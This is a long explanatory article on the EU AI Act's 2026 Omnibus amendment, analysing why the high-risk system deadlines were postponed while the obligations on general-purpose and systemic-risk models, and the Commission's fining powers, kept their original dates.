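# Why the EU kept its rules for the most capable AI models on schedule while delaying its rules for high-risk AI systems

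## The two sets of rules and what happened to each

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. Article 2, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU. Lawmakers staggered the start of the Act's parts between February 2025 and August 2027.

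In July 2026, a few days before the largest of those stages, the EU changed the timetable with an amending law, the AI Omnibus. Makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, got another twelve to sixteen months to comply. Developers of the most capable AI models got no extra time, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine them.

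### Systems sorted by use, models sorted by capability

The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. A system turns an input into an output that people or machines act on, such as a prediction, text, recommendation or decision. A model is the trained component underneath. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a general-purpose model competently performs a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. A large language model fits that description, while a chatbot or CV-sorting tool that runs on it is a system.

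The rules for an AI system depend almost entirely on how it is used. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to systems with minimal or no risk. The high-risk level is just below the bans, and a system can qualify for it under either of two annexes.

Annex III lists sensitive areas, which Privacy Laws & Business' *European Parliament approves its negotiating position on the AI Digital Omnibus* summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. The Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates loan applicants' credit. If a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk of harm, its provider may treat it as not high-risk, as long as the provider documents that judgement and registers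 the system in an EU database.

Annex I lists EU product-safety laws covering goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is either such a product or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale. The Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

The Act uses a different test for models. Chapter V places some duties on developers of all general-purpose models and extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes two ways a model can enter this class. The first is for its capabilities to match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training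 has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The second is for the Commission to designate it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A developer of a model in this class has the same duties whether customers use the model to write poems or to screen loan applicants.

### What companies have to do, and who checks

The high-risk duties are in Chapter III, and most of them fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, check the system's data for quality and bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give users proper instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system. Before the first sale, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal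 check that the system meets these requirements. Providers of most Annex III systems do this check themselves. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to recital 43 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus. AI in Annex I products goes through the existing procedure for that product.

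Deployers have fewer duties than providers. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the original law, defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal use, so a bank or a town council can be one. Some deployers must assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

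Every developer of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists them. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
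- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
- It must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or what counts as adequate mitigation. Until a European standard exists, developers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance, and those who don't must convince the Commission that another method is adequate. The high-risk requirements are also general, and Chapter III relies on harmonised standards to fill in the detail, but the European standards bodies that write them were late.

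Enforcement differs as well. For most systems the job belongs to market surveillance authorities, which each member state has to appoint, equip and pay for. For models the Commission has exclusive competence, a point the European Parliament and Council restated in recital 31 of the Omnibus, and it acts through its AI Office. The Act accordingly has a separate enforcement section for model developers, visible in the chapter list of the European Commission's *Article 53*. (The AI Office also supervises certain systems, and the Omnibus enlarged that role.)

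One product can come under both sets of rules. Suppose a software firm licenses a large language model above the 10^25 threshold and builds a recruitment tool on it. The model's developer answers to the AI Office, while the software firm answers to a national authority for the tool and has to show that it is fit for judging job applicants. Under the amended timetable, the developer's duties already apply in full, but the firm's high-risk duties start only in December 2027.

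### The old dates and the new ones

Article 113 of the Act contains the timetable. The law firm Mishcon de Reya has the original wording in its *Article 113*, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* has the amended wording.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses (hiring, credit, exams) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
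| High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products (medical devices, toys, lifts) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on all general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Systemic-risk duties (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's powers to investigate and fine model developers | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The last row follows from Article 113, which brings the model chapter forward to August 2025, except for Article 101 on fines for model developers. It does not bring forward the section on the Commission's investigative powers either. Both therefore apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. For their first year, the model duties were legally binding, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them.

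The Annex III duties and the Commission's powers over model developers were originally due to apply from the same date. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by rewriting point (c) of Article 113. It did not change point (b), which governs the model chapter, or the general application date.

The delay also increases the number of high-risk systems that will be exempt from the rules. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Under recital 39, once one unit has been lawfully sold, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

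### How the AI Omnibus became law

In the EU's ordinary procedure, the Commission drafts a law, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU then amend and adopt it. Citizens elect the Parliament, while the Council represents the member states' governments. Parliament and the Council each settle a negotiating position, or mandate, and their representatives then meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues to agree on a single text.

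The European Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November, alongside a separate proposal on data and cybersecurity law. Under the draft, the high-risk duties would begin once the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available, with a delay of up to 16 months, according to *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) by the technology-law society SCL. The latest dates the draft allowed later became law.

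National ambassadors approved the Council's negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, were in charge of the file in Parliament (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. That position replaced the Commission's movable start date with fixed dates.

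Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but missed that target because they disagreed about the Annex I products, particularly how far to exempt industrial goods, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Negotiators eventually agreed on a carve-out for machinery, and they struck a deal on 7 May. *Omnibus Agreement*, by the law firm Linklaters, points out that without a deal the Annex III duties would have started in August, before companies had the key standards and guidelines.

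Parliament approved the deal on 16 June with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The majority was smaller than in March. The Council of the EU adopted the law on 29 June. Its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the high-risk dates as the part of the package that the negotiators had treated "with utmost priority". According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Official Journal published the text on 24 July and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

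### The question

Delaying one set of rules and leaving the other alone was a choice that could be made at three points: in the Commission's draft, in the Parliament's and Council's negotiating mandates, or in the agreement between them. The negotiators' working table of 8 May, a version of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the draft, each mandate and the agreement in separate columns.

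The Commission's draft postponed the high-risk duties and, in Linklaters' reading, proposed no material change to the obligations on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council could have added such a change in their mandates. The procedure allowed them to go beyond the Commission's proposals, and they did, most visibly by adding a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. The negotiations on the final deal were the last chance to trade a delay for models against something else. The final text amends only one article of the model chapter, Article 56, on how the Commission monitors and assesses codes of practice.

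Lawmakers could postpone the high-risk duties by changing a date because those duties had not begun, but delaying the model duties, which had applied since August 2025, would have meant suspending law already in force. The high-risk duties are more comparable to the Commission's enforcement powers over model developers, since neither had taken effect when the Commission wrote its draft. The question is why the Commission, Parliament and the Council all postponed the high-risk duties while none of them secured a postponement of those powers or a suspension of the model duties.

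There are several competing explanations, and more than one may be true. They are also not all about the same stage of the process. For example, the Commission's own interests can explain its draft, but they do not alone explain why members of the European Parliament and national governments went along with it.

- The high-risk rules lacked standards and national authorities, which is the reason the lawmakers gave in the Omnibus itself, while the model rules already had a code of practice and a supervisor.
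- The high-risk rules would have imposed costs on a broad range of European businesses, and the systemic-risk rules impose them on a few very large developers.
- The Commission and the leading developers had already committed themselves to the code of practice of July 2025, so a retreat would have been costly for both.
- Most of the companies under the systemic-risk rules are American, and European politicians had reasons to keep a hold on them.
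- The Commission wrote the first draft and had no wish to weaken rules that its own AI Office enforces.
- Lawmakers saw the most capable models as the more serious and more urgent danger.
- The contrast is smaller than the dates suggest, because the model rules that survived ask less of developers, or have less force behind them, than a reader of the timetable would suppose.

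## The view that one set of rules was ready and the other was not

The official explanation is that neither companies nor regulators were prepared for the high-risk rules. In the memorandum attached to its November 2025 proposal, the Commission reported delays in appointing national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, the outside organisations that check certain products before sale. It also reported a lack of harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools. It warned that these gaps could significantly raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation. Recital 2 of the draft, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers justify a law, contains the same reasoning. Parliament and the Council kept it almost unchanged in the adopted text of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

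The Commission gave no comparable explanation for leaving the model rules alone. In the memorandum, it noted that they already applied and listed the code of practice among the initiatives that make the Act clearer. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, came closer to drawing the contrast in *AI omnibus* (2026). It argued that companies could not realistically comply with the high-risk duties without standards and working authorities, whereas the model duties were in force, "supported by a code of practice in the absence of harmonised standards".

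### What companies were waiting for

The high-risk chapter requires providers to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify how the maker of a CV-sorting tool should measure errors or how many are too many. Harmonised standards are meant to provide methods for answering such questions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requests standards or related documents on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

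Harmonised standards are optional, but if a company uses one, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company without a standard has to work out its own method and risks an authority later finding it inadequate.

That presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. DIGITALEUROPE says companies then typically need at least 12 months to build the standard into their products and procedures. The association has an interest in giving a high estimate, but companies plainly need some time, since a standard on data quality is of little help to a company that has already trained its system on the wrong data.

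### How late the standards were

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. It sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work on AI through a joint committee. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), the committee's presentation to national officials, gives the original deadline as April 2025. If the organisations had met that deadline, companies would have had about 16 months before the Annex III duties began.

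In 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, reported that work on the standards had gone more slowly than expected, partly because participants struggled to agree on which new standards the Act required. That September CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of "significant delays". The following April, Euronews (2025) reported that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

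The Commission's revised request nevertheless set a deadline of 31 August 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, signed it on 23 June, ten weeks before that deadline and two months after the standards organisations had publicly said they needed until 2026. (The committee's presentation puts the new deadline in August 2026, but the signed decision has 2025.)

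In September 2025 the committee told the Council's working party to expect the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. It described the work as technically complex and the first of its kind. Organisations from more than 20 countries were trying to reach consensus, and many of the experts were new to drafting standards.

A month later the two organisations announced emergency measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in public consultation could skip the usual formal vote. Even with these shortcuts, the organisations were aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026, after the Annex III duties were due to start. When the Commission published its proposal about a month after the decision, it therefore had good reason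 to believe that the standards would miss the legal deadline.

On 2 August 2026, the original start date for Annex III systems, companies could not rely on a harmonised standard for any of the ten subjects. The first standard written for the Act covers quality management and was the subject of CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published on 30 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard was adopted on 12 July but took legal effect only on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

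### The missing authorities, and what the Commission could have done itself

The lack of national authorities is a weaker reason for delay. Member states had to appoint them by August 2025, but DIGITALEUROPE found six months later that only a limited number had done so. It added that several authorities did not expect to be able to enforce the rules fully before 2027. Without a functioning authority, a company has nobody to ask for guidance, and one that sells across the EU may face different interpretations in different countries. But companies can also more easily ignore a duty when there is no regulator to enforce it. The lack of regulators therefore justifies a delay mainly because conscientious companies would pay for compliance while their competitors waited.

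The shortage of conformity assessment bodies affects even fewer systems. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, so the shortage cannot explain why makers of hiring or credit-scoring tools got more time. It does affect makers of biometric systems and of products such as medical devices, who may need an outside body's approval before they can sell.

Some of the missing tools were the Commission's own responsibility. Under Article 41 of the Act, it can write "common specifications", technical rules that carry the same presumption of conformity as standards, if the standards organisations miss their deadline and no standard is likely within a reasonable time. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews in April 2025 that it might consider temporary alternatives. By November it had instead proposed a delay, and it was still preparing its own guidelines on which systems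 count as high-risk and what their providers must do.

Common specifications would also have taken time, and the Commission would have been writing them on subjects where the specialists had already fallen behind schedule. An impact assessment might have compared that option with a delay. The Commission did not prepare one, saying that its amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare meaningfully. Instead, it issued a staff working document explaining the reasoning behind the amendments and their expected effects.

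Supervision was simpler for models because the AI Office was the only supervisor, and developers did not have to wait for 27 governments to appoint one. The written guidance, though, had less legal force than the harmonised standards that were missing for high-risk systems. According to recital 41 of the adopted text, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A developer can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but does not get the legal protection that a harmonised standard would provide. The model rules were ready in the sense that developers had a usable document and knew which regulator would use it to assess them.

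### Changing a future date or suspending existing law

Supporters of the official explanation can also point out that the model duties were already in force when the Commission published its draft. Suspending an existing duty, unlike postponing a future one, changes present obligations. It penalises companies that spent money to comply on time and rewards those that did not. It also removes a protection the public already has, which is harder to defend than making the public wait longer for a new one.

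This argument has some force, but the Omnibus shows that the Commission, Parliament and the Council were all willing to relax a rule already in force when they considered it too burdensome. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The Commission proposed removing that duty from companies and having governments and the Commission encourage training instead. It argued that a uniform obligation was ineffective and burdened smaller firms in particular. Parliament and the Council kept a duty on companies but weakened it, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

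AI literacy is minor compared with the systemic-risk duties, and softening a training requirement is less drastic than suspending a chapter of the Act. The example shows only that the calendar made changing the model duties more awkward, not impossible. The calendar also does not explain why the Commission's power to fine model developers kept its date, since that power, like the high-risk duties, had not yet taken effect.

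### July 2025, when the model rules were late too

In the summer of 2025, neither set of duties had started, and both lacked the documents meant to explain them. The Act required the code of practice for general-purpose models to be ready by 2 May. King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission received the final version on 10 July, three weeks before the model duties took effect. Late guidance alone therefore does not explain why the EU postponed only the high-risk rules.

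Governments had already raised the possibility of a delay. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, reported that a "stop the clock" option had come up formally at a meeting of ministers, where Czechia put forward a proposal. According to CADE's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays*, Virkkunen told the ministers at that meeting, in Luxembourg on 6 June, that delaying parts of the Act should remain an option in case the supporting documents came too late. Her condition was that the documents should arrive before the duties they supported, but she did not promise companies a set period to study them.

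On 3 July a group of European chief executives asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect. In an open letter published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, they said this would allow time for "reasonable implementation by companies" and for further simplification of the rules. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and complained that the model duties were about to begin although the code "has yet to be released".

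In *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, Kroet put the number of companies that signed at more than 40. The list as now posted has 58 names, some from trade associations. It includes the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and TotalEnergies, which are far more likely to use general-purpose models than to develop the most advanced ones. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, the French model developer, and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, also signed.

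The Commission refused the next day. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), Regnier said there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". He said that Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into law, that the Commission had to enforce that law, and that there was "very little we can do about it".

Regnier was more flexible about the code. It was voluntary, so the Commission could discuss with industry when signatories would start to apply it, and the end of 2025 was under consideration. He gave no date for the high-risk standards. A reporter pointed out that Virkkunen had told Politico they would be ready the following month, although the standards organisations did not expect to finish until the summer of 2026. Regnier replied that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready", and noted that they mattered mainly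 for the high-risk provisions.

In the same interview, according to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Virkkunen said the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, and that the state of the standards would influence the decision. She was already considering a delay for high-risk systems alone while businesses were asking for one that covered models as well. This fits the readiness explanation well and makes Regnier's refusal look less final than it sounded.

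### What the refusal shows

The code was ten weeks late, but the EU refused to delay the duties for models, which began on time. This rules out the simplest form of the official explanation, in which late guidance automatically delays the duties.

A more careful version of this view is correct, because only the code was ready in time by the condition Virkkunen had set in June. On 4 July the Commission expected to publish the code within days, and it did. The high-risk standards were then at least a year away, and the first of them gained legal effect ten weeks after the original compliance deadline.

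Three weeks was still very little time for a model developer to read the final code and change its practices, particularly if a company needs 12 months to absorb a harmonised standard. The schedule was tolerable because developers could not be fined until 2 August 2026, nearly 13 months after the code was published. The high-risk timetable had no such gap between duties and fines, since national authorities could have enforced the Annex III duties from the day they began. Lawmakers had to delay those duties to give providers of high-risk systems a comparable period with finished guidance and no risk of penalties.

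The two sets of rules also differed in how much time was left to change them. Parliament and the Council would have had to approve a formal change to the model dates within a month. EU laws took around 20 months on average in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, by DIGITALEUROPE's count, and the Omnibus took eight months even under deadline pressure. For the Annex III rules, the Commission still had 13 months. It could refuse a delay in July, see whether the standards improved, and propose one later. By September its wording already left room for a delay. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reports that Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium".

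The readiness explanation accounts less well for the Commission's change of position on high-risk systems between July and November 2025. The Commission had known about serious delays to the standards since September 2024, and in July 2025 they were already expected to arrive in 2026. The standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, then missed the August deadline and resorted to emergency measures, and many member states failed to appoint their authorities on time. These events strengthened the case for a delay, but none of them can have been much of a surprise. Businesses and some governments were pressing for a postponement throughout. The late standards can explain why the Commission had a good reason to act, but they leave open how much political pressure it needed before it did.

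Industry's requests changed too. In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE asked for more time on the high-risk duties and some transparency duties, but not for a pause in the model rules. One possible reason is that the code had addressed the complaint in the July letter. The comparison is imperfect because the association and the letter's signatories do not represent the same companies.

### From a readiness test to fixed dates

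The movable start date in the Commission's draft closely matched the Commission's stated reason for the delay. Annex III duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that the tools were ready, and Annex I duties 12 months after, so the duties could have started earlier if the tools had been ready sooner.

The final law replaced this mechanism with fixed delays, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists among the main compromises of the negotiations. In recital 40, Parliament and the Council repeated the argument about missing standards and authorities, but they set dates that apply regardless of when the tools arrive. They told the Commission to have its support measures in place in good time to avoid further delays.

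Companies reasonably objected to the movable date because they would have had to plan around a decision that the Commission could take at any time, and six months was half of what DIGITALEUROPE considered necessary. Fixed dates solved that problem, but the high-risk duties will now start in December 2027 whether the standards are finished early or some are still missing.

The margin is small. The quality management standard reached the Official Journal three months after it was adopted. If CEN and CENELEC adopt the remaining standards at the end of 2026 and the Commission reviews them at the same speed, those standards will take legal effect around the end of March 2027. Providers of hiring and credit-scoring systems would then have about eight months to apply them.

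## The view that the costs fell on different companies

Another explanation is that EU politicians mainly wanted to spare companies at home, which were asking for a delay. The high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of companies across the EU, many of which could hope for their own government's support. The systemic-risk rules apply to about a dozen developers, most of them American, so on this view politicians had little reason to delay them.

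### Thousands of firms and a dozen developers

The figures for high-risk systems come from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the November proposal. The calculation starts with the 1.65 million enterprises in the EU that have ten or more employees. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 13.5% of enterprises this size use AI, which makes about 222,750. The Commission then assumed that a third of these firms also develop AI, and that a tenth of the developers make high-risk systems:

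222,750 ÷ 3 × 0.1 = 7,425 firms

Only the starting figures are statistics. The Commission gave no source for the one-third share, and the one-tenth share is the middle of a range from 5% to 15%, which would put the total between about 3,700 and 11,100. Officials needed the number for a minor purpose, which was to calculate what firms would save if they no longer had to register systems exempt from the high-risk category. The total leaves out developers with fewer than ten employees and organisations that only use a high-risk system, such as a bank that buys credit-scoring software. Providers probably number in the thousands, and many more organisations had some interest in a delay.

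On the other side, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 models that probably reached the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. Sorted by the developer's home country, the list looks like this:

| Country | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu | 4 |
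| France | Mistral | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

The list stops in mid-2025, and some of these models may never have gone on sale in the EU. Many of the estimates are also rough. Where developers published too little, Epoch inferred the computing power from test scores. When it checked this method against known cases, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might be above the threshold.

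The national pattern has held since then. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models. But the group of companies may grow. In a separate forecast, Epoch AI warned that regulators who use a fixed threshold will have to either deal with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

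### What compliance cost, and what a delay saved

Estimates of the cost of compliance for one high-risk system vary widely. The Commission's original impact assessment for the Act put two of the cost categories, documentation and user information, at about €8,000 combined. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system, and a 2021 estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17% of a system's total cost. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. If the German figure held for one system at each of the 7,425 firms, the initial cost would total about $4.5 billion.

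The Commission's estimate of what the delay would save is far smaller. In the original impact assessment, it had put the cost to all providers of high-risk systems at €100–500 million a year at most, plus about €100 million for verification, provided that harmonised standards were available. In 2025 it estimated that these costs would be 34% higher without standards:

0.34 × (€100–500 million + €100 million) = €68–204 million a year

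The 34% comes from a survey of companies in the AI Pact, whose members promise to follow some of the Act's requirements early. A fifth of the respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13.33% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 26.67% expected 20–50%. The other 40% could not give a figure. The Commission did not show how it averaged the answers, but its result reappears if one takes 80% for the top group and the midpoint for the other two:

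0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 ≈ 34

The weights in this calculation add up to 0.6. The other 0.4 represents the companies that gave no figure, so the calculation counts them as expecting no increase. Excluding these companies raises the average to about 57% and the annual saving to between €113 million and €340 million.

The estimate also rests on very few answers. The Commission received 44 responses to the whole survey and let companies choose which sections to fill in. The percentages for this question are possible only with 15 or 30 respondents, so either three or six companies expected the steepest rise. All of them had volunteered for the AI Pact, and nearly half of the survey's respondents had more than 750 employees. The estimate is little more than a guess, though the way it was calculated makes it more likely to be too low than too high.

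Even the corrected figure is modest. The Commission's range works out to €9,000 to €27,000 a year for each of the 7,425 firms. The Commission also expected that dropping the AI-literacy duty would save businesses up to €223 million a year, so the delay was not clearly the most valuable item in the package. The view that compliance costs drove the delay therefore depends on the real costs being much higher than the Commission estimated, which the German figure makes plausible.

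There are hardly any estimates of what the systemic-risk duties cost. The Commission proposed no relief from them, so its table of savings leaves them out. The code of practice only advises developers that assessing and mitigating these risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices", so the cost is unlikely to be trivial.

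Developers at this level can afford more, though. Epoch cites comments from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A bill of $600,000 would add little to that budget, but it could prevent a recruitment-software firm with 30 employees from putting its product on sale.

### Why the smaller group should have lobbied better

Two well-known theories of interest groups predict that a few rich companies will usually get more from lawmakers than thousands of small ones, so the difference in numbers does not explain the outcome by itself.

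The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups find it harder than small ones to campaign for a shared benefit. A delay benefits every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to obtain it, so each firm is tempted to let the others pay for the campaign. The temptation is stronger in a large group because each firm's share of the benefit is smaller. If a delay is worth €204 million a year to 7,425 equal firms, each gains about €27,000, which would not pay for one full-time lobbyist in Brussels. If seven developers shared the same €204 million, each would gain about €29 million and could sensibly pay for an entire campaign alone.

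In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The systemic-risk rules impose costs on a few companies and are meant to protect everyone from large-scale harm. Wilson expected companies to fight such rules hard and most of the beneficiaries to hardly notice them. He thought such rules depended on a politician or campaigner who could rouse the public, a pattern he called "entrepreneurial politics". The high-risk rules spread both their costs and their benefits more widely, so organised lobbying should matter less.

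These theories imply that the model rules should have been easier to delay, but they kept their dates. Olson's exceptions to his theory partly explain this. He argued that large groups can organise through associations that offer members other services, or when one member is big enough to pay for the campaign itself. The companies facing the high-risk rules had associations such as DIGITALEUROPE and the VDMA, which represents German machine builders, and they included Siemens, Bosch and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The job applicants and borrowers whom the rules protect had much weaker representation. In the Commission's consultations, consumer associations and other NGOs argued against slowing down, while businesses of all sizes complained about the timetable.

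Nationality must explain the rest. An American developer can hire as many lobbyists as Siemens, but it has no head of government in the Council to take up its case. The US government can press the EU from outside, but it has no vote. If this is right, the EU should have given the most relief where a large European company and its government asked for it together. The negotiations in April and May 2026 provided a test of this.

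### The fight over industrial AI

The dispute was about AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which are listed in two sections. Products under Section A, including machinery, toys and medical devices, have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B, such as aircraft, the Commission writes AI requirements into the sector's own rules instead. Parliament wanted to move the Section A laws to Section B, so that the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to any of their twelve sectors.

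Supporters of the move said these products were already heavily regulated and a second set of rules would duplicate work. The VDMA argued that existing law strictly governs machine safety, including the use of AI. In a statement reproduced in PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, it called the Omnibus the last chance to prevent double regulation.

Others thought the plan would create more problems than it solved. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, argues that it would have replaced one general law with a set of possibly inconsistent sector rules. Standards bodies, already behind schedule, would have had more standards to write. Companies would also have faced legal uncertainty until the Commission updated each sector's law, for which Parliament had set no date.

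Most member states shared these doubts. According to the news service Table.Media, Parliament's negotiators made their case in an unofficial paper in mid-April and found a counter-proposal from the Council inadequate. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, then joined in, promising at the opening of the Hannover Messe industrial fair on 19 April to push "where possible, to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket". He said industrial AI needed more freedom than other areas such as consumer use, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). The relief he asked for covered the part of the AI market where German companies are strong but not the part where American companies lead.

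The other governments resisted at first, and on 23 April Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that they had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI. According to Caroli, Merz lobbied the Commission and other governments directly, disregarding the Social Democrats in his coalition. The talks collapsed in late April over the proposed move to Section B. heise's *Blockade in Brussels* traced the demand to the European People's Party, the centre-right group in Parliament, and said the aim was to protect companies like Siemens and Bosch from double regulation. The Commission had firmly opposed the exemption but was beginning to soften.

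Over the following week, supporters of the exemption won over more governments, including France and Italy. The negotiators met again on the night of 6 May and reached a deal at 4:30 the next morning. Of the twelve sectors, only machinery left the high-risk regime. A news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre links this exclusion to calls from Siemens and ASML. For medical devices, toys and other products, the negotiators told the Commission to sort out overlaps later through implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under an existing law.

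Machine makers still have to follow the EU's Machinery Regulation. Bracy explains in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the deal lets the Commission add AI-specific health and safety requirements to that law through delegated acts, and gives it until August 2028 to do so. Until then, the protection is incomplete. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the example of a forklift that fails to recognise a person, never engages its emergency brake, and keeps no record that would show why its AI failed. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee.

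Machinery got the most generous treatment of any industry in these talks, and no government appears to have lobbied as hard for any other. DIGITALEUROPE complained that the deal left the medical device sector with overlapping duties, even though 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are start-ups or small and medium-sized firms. If sympathy for small businesses had decided the matter, those companies would have had at least as good a claim as Siemens, but machinery had a chancellor willing to hold up the law for it.

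The victory was also narrow and late. In *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus*, Markeviciute calls the outcome far more modest than expected and reports that some member states blamed Germany for not cooperating in time. Merz needed support from France and Italy to get one sector out of twelve. Support from a large member state helped but did not guarantee that other governments would agree.

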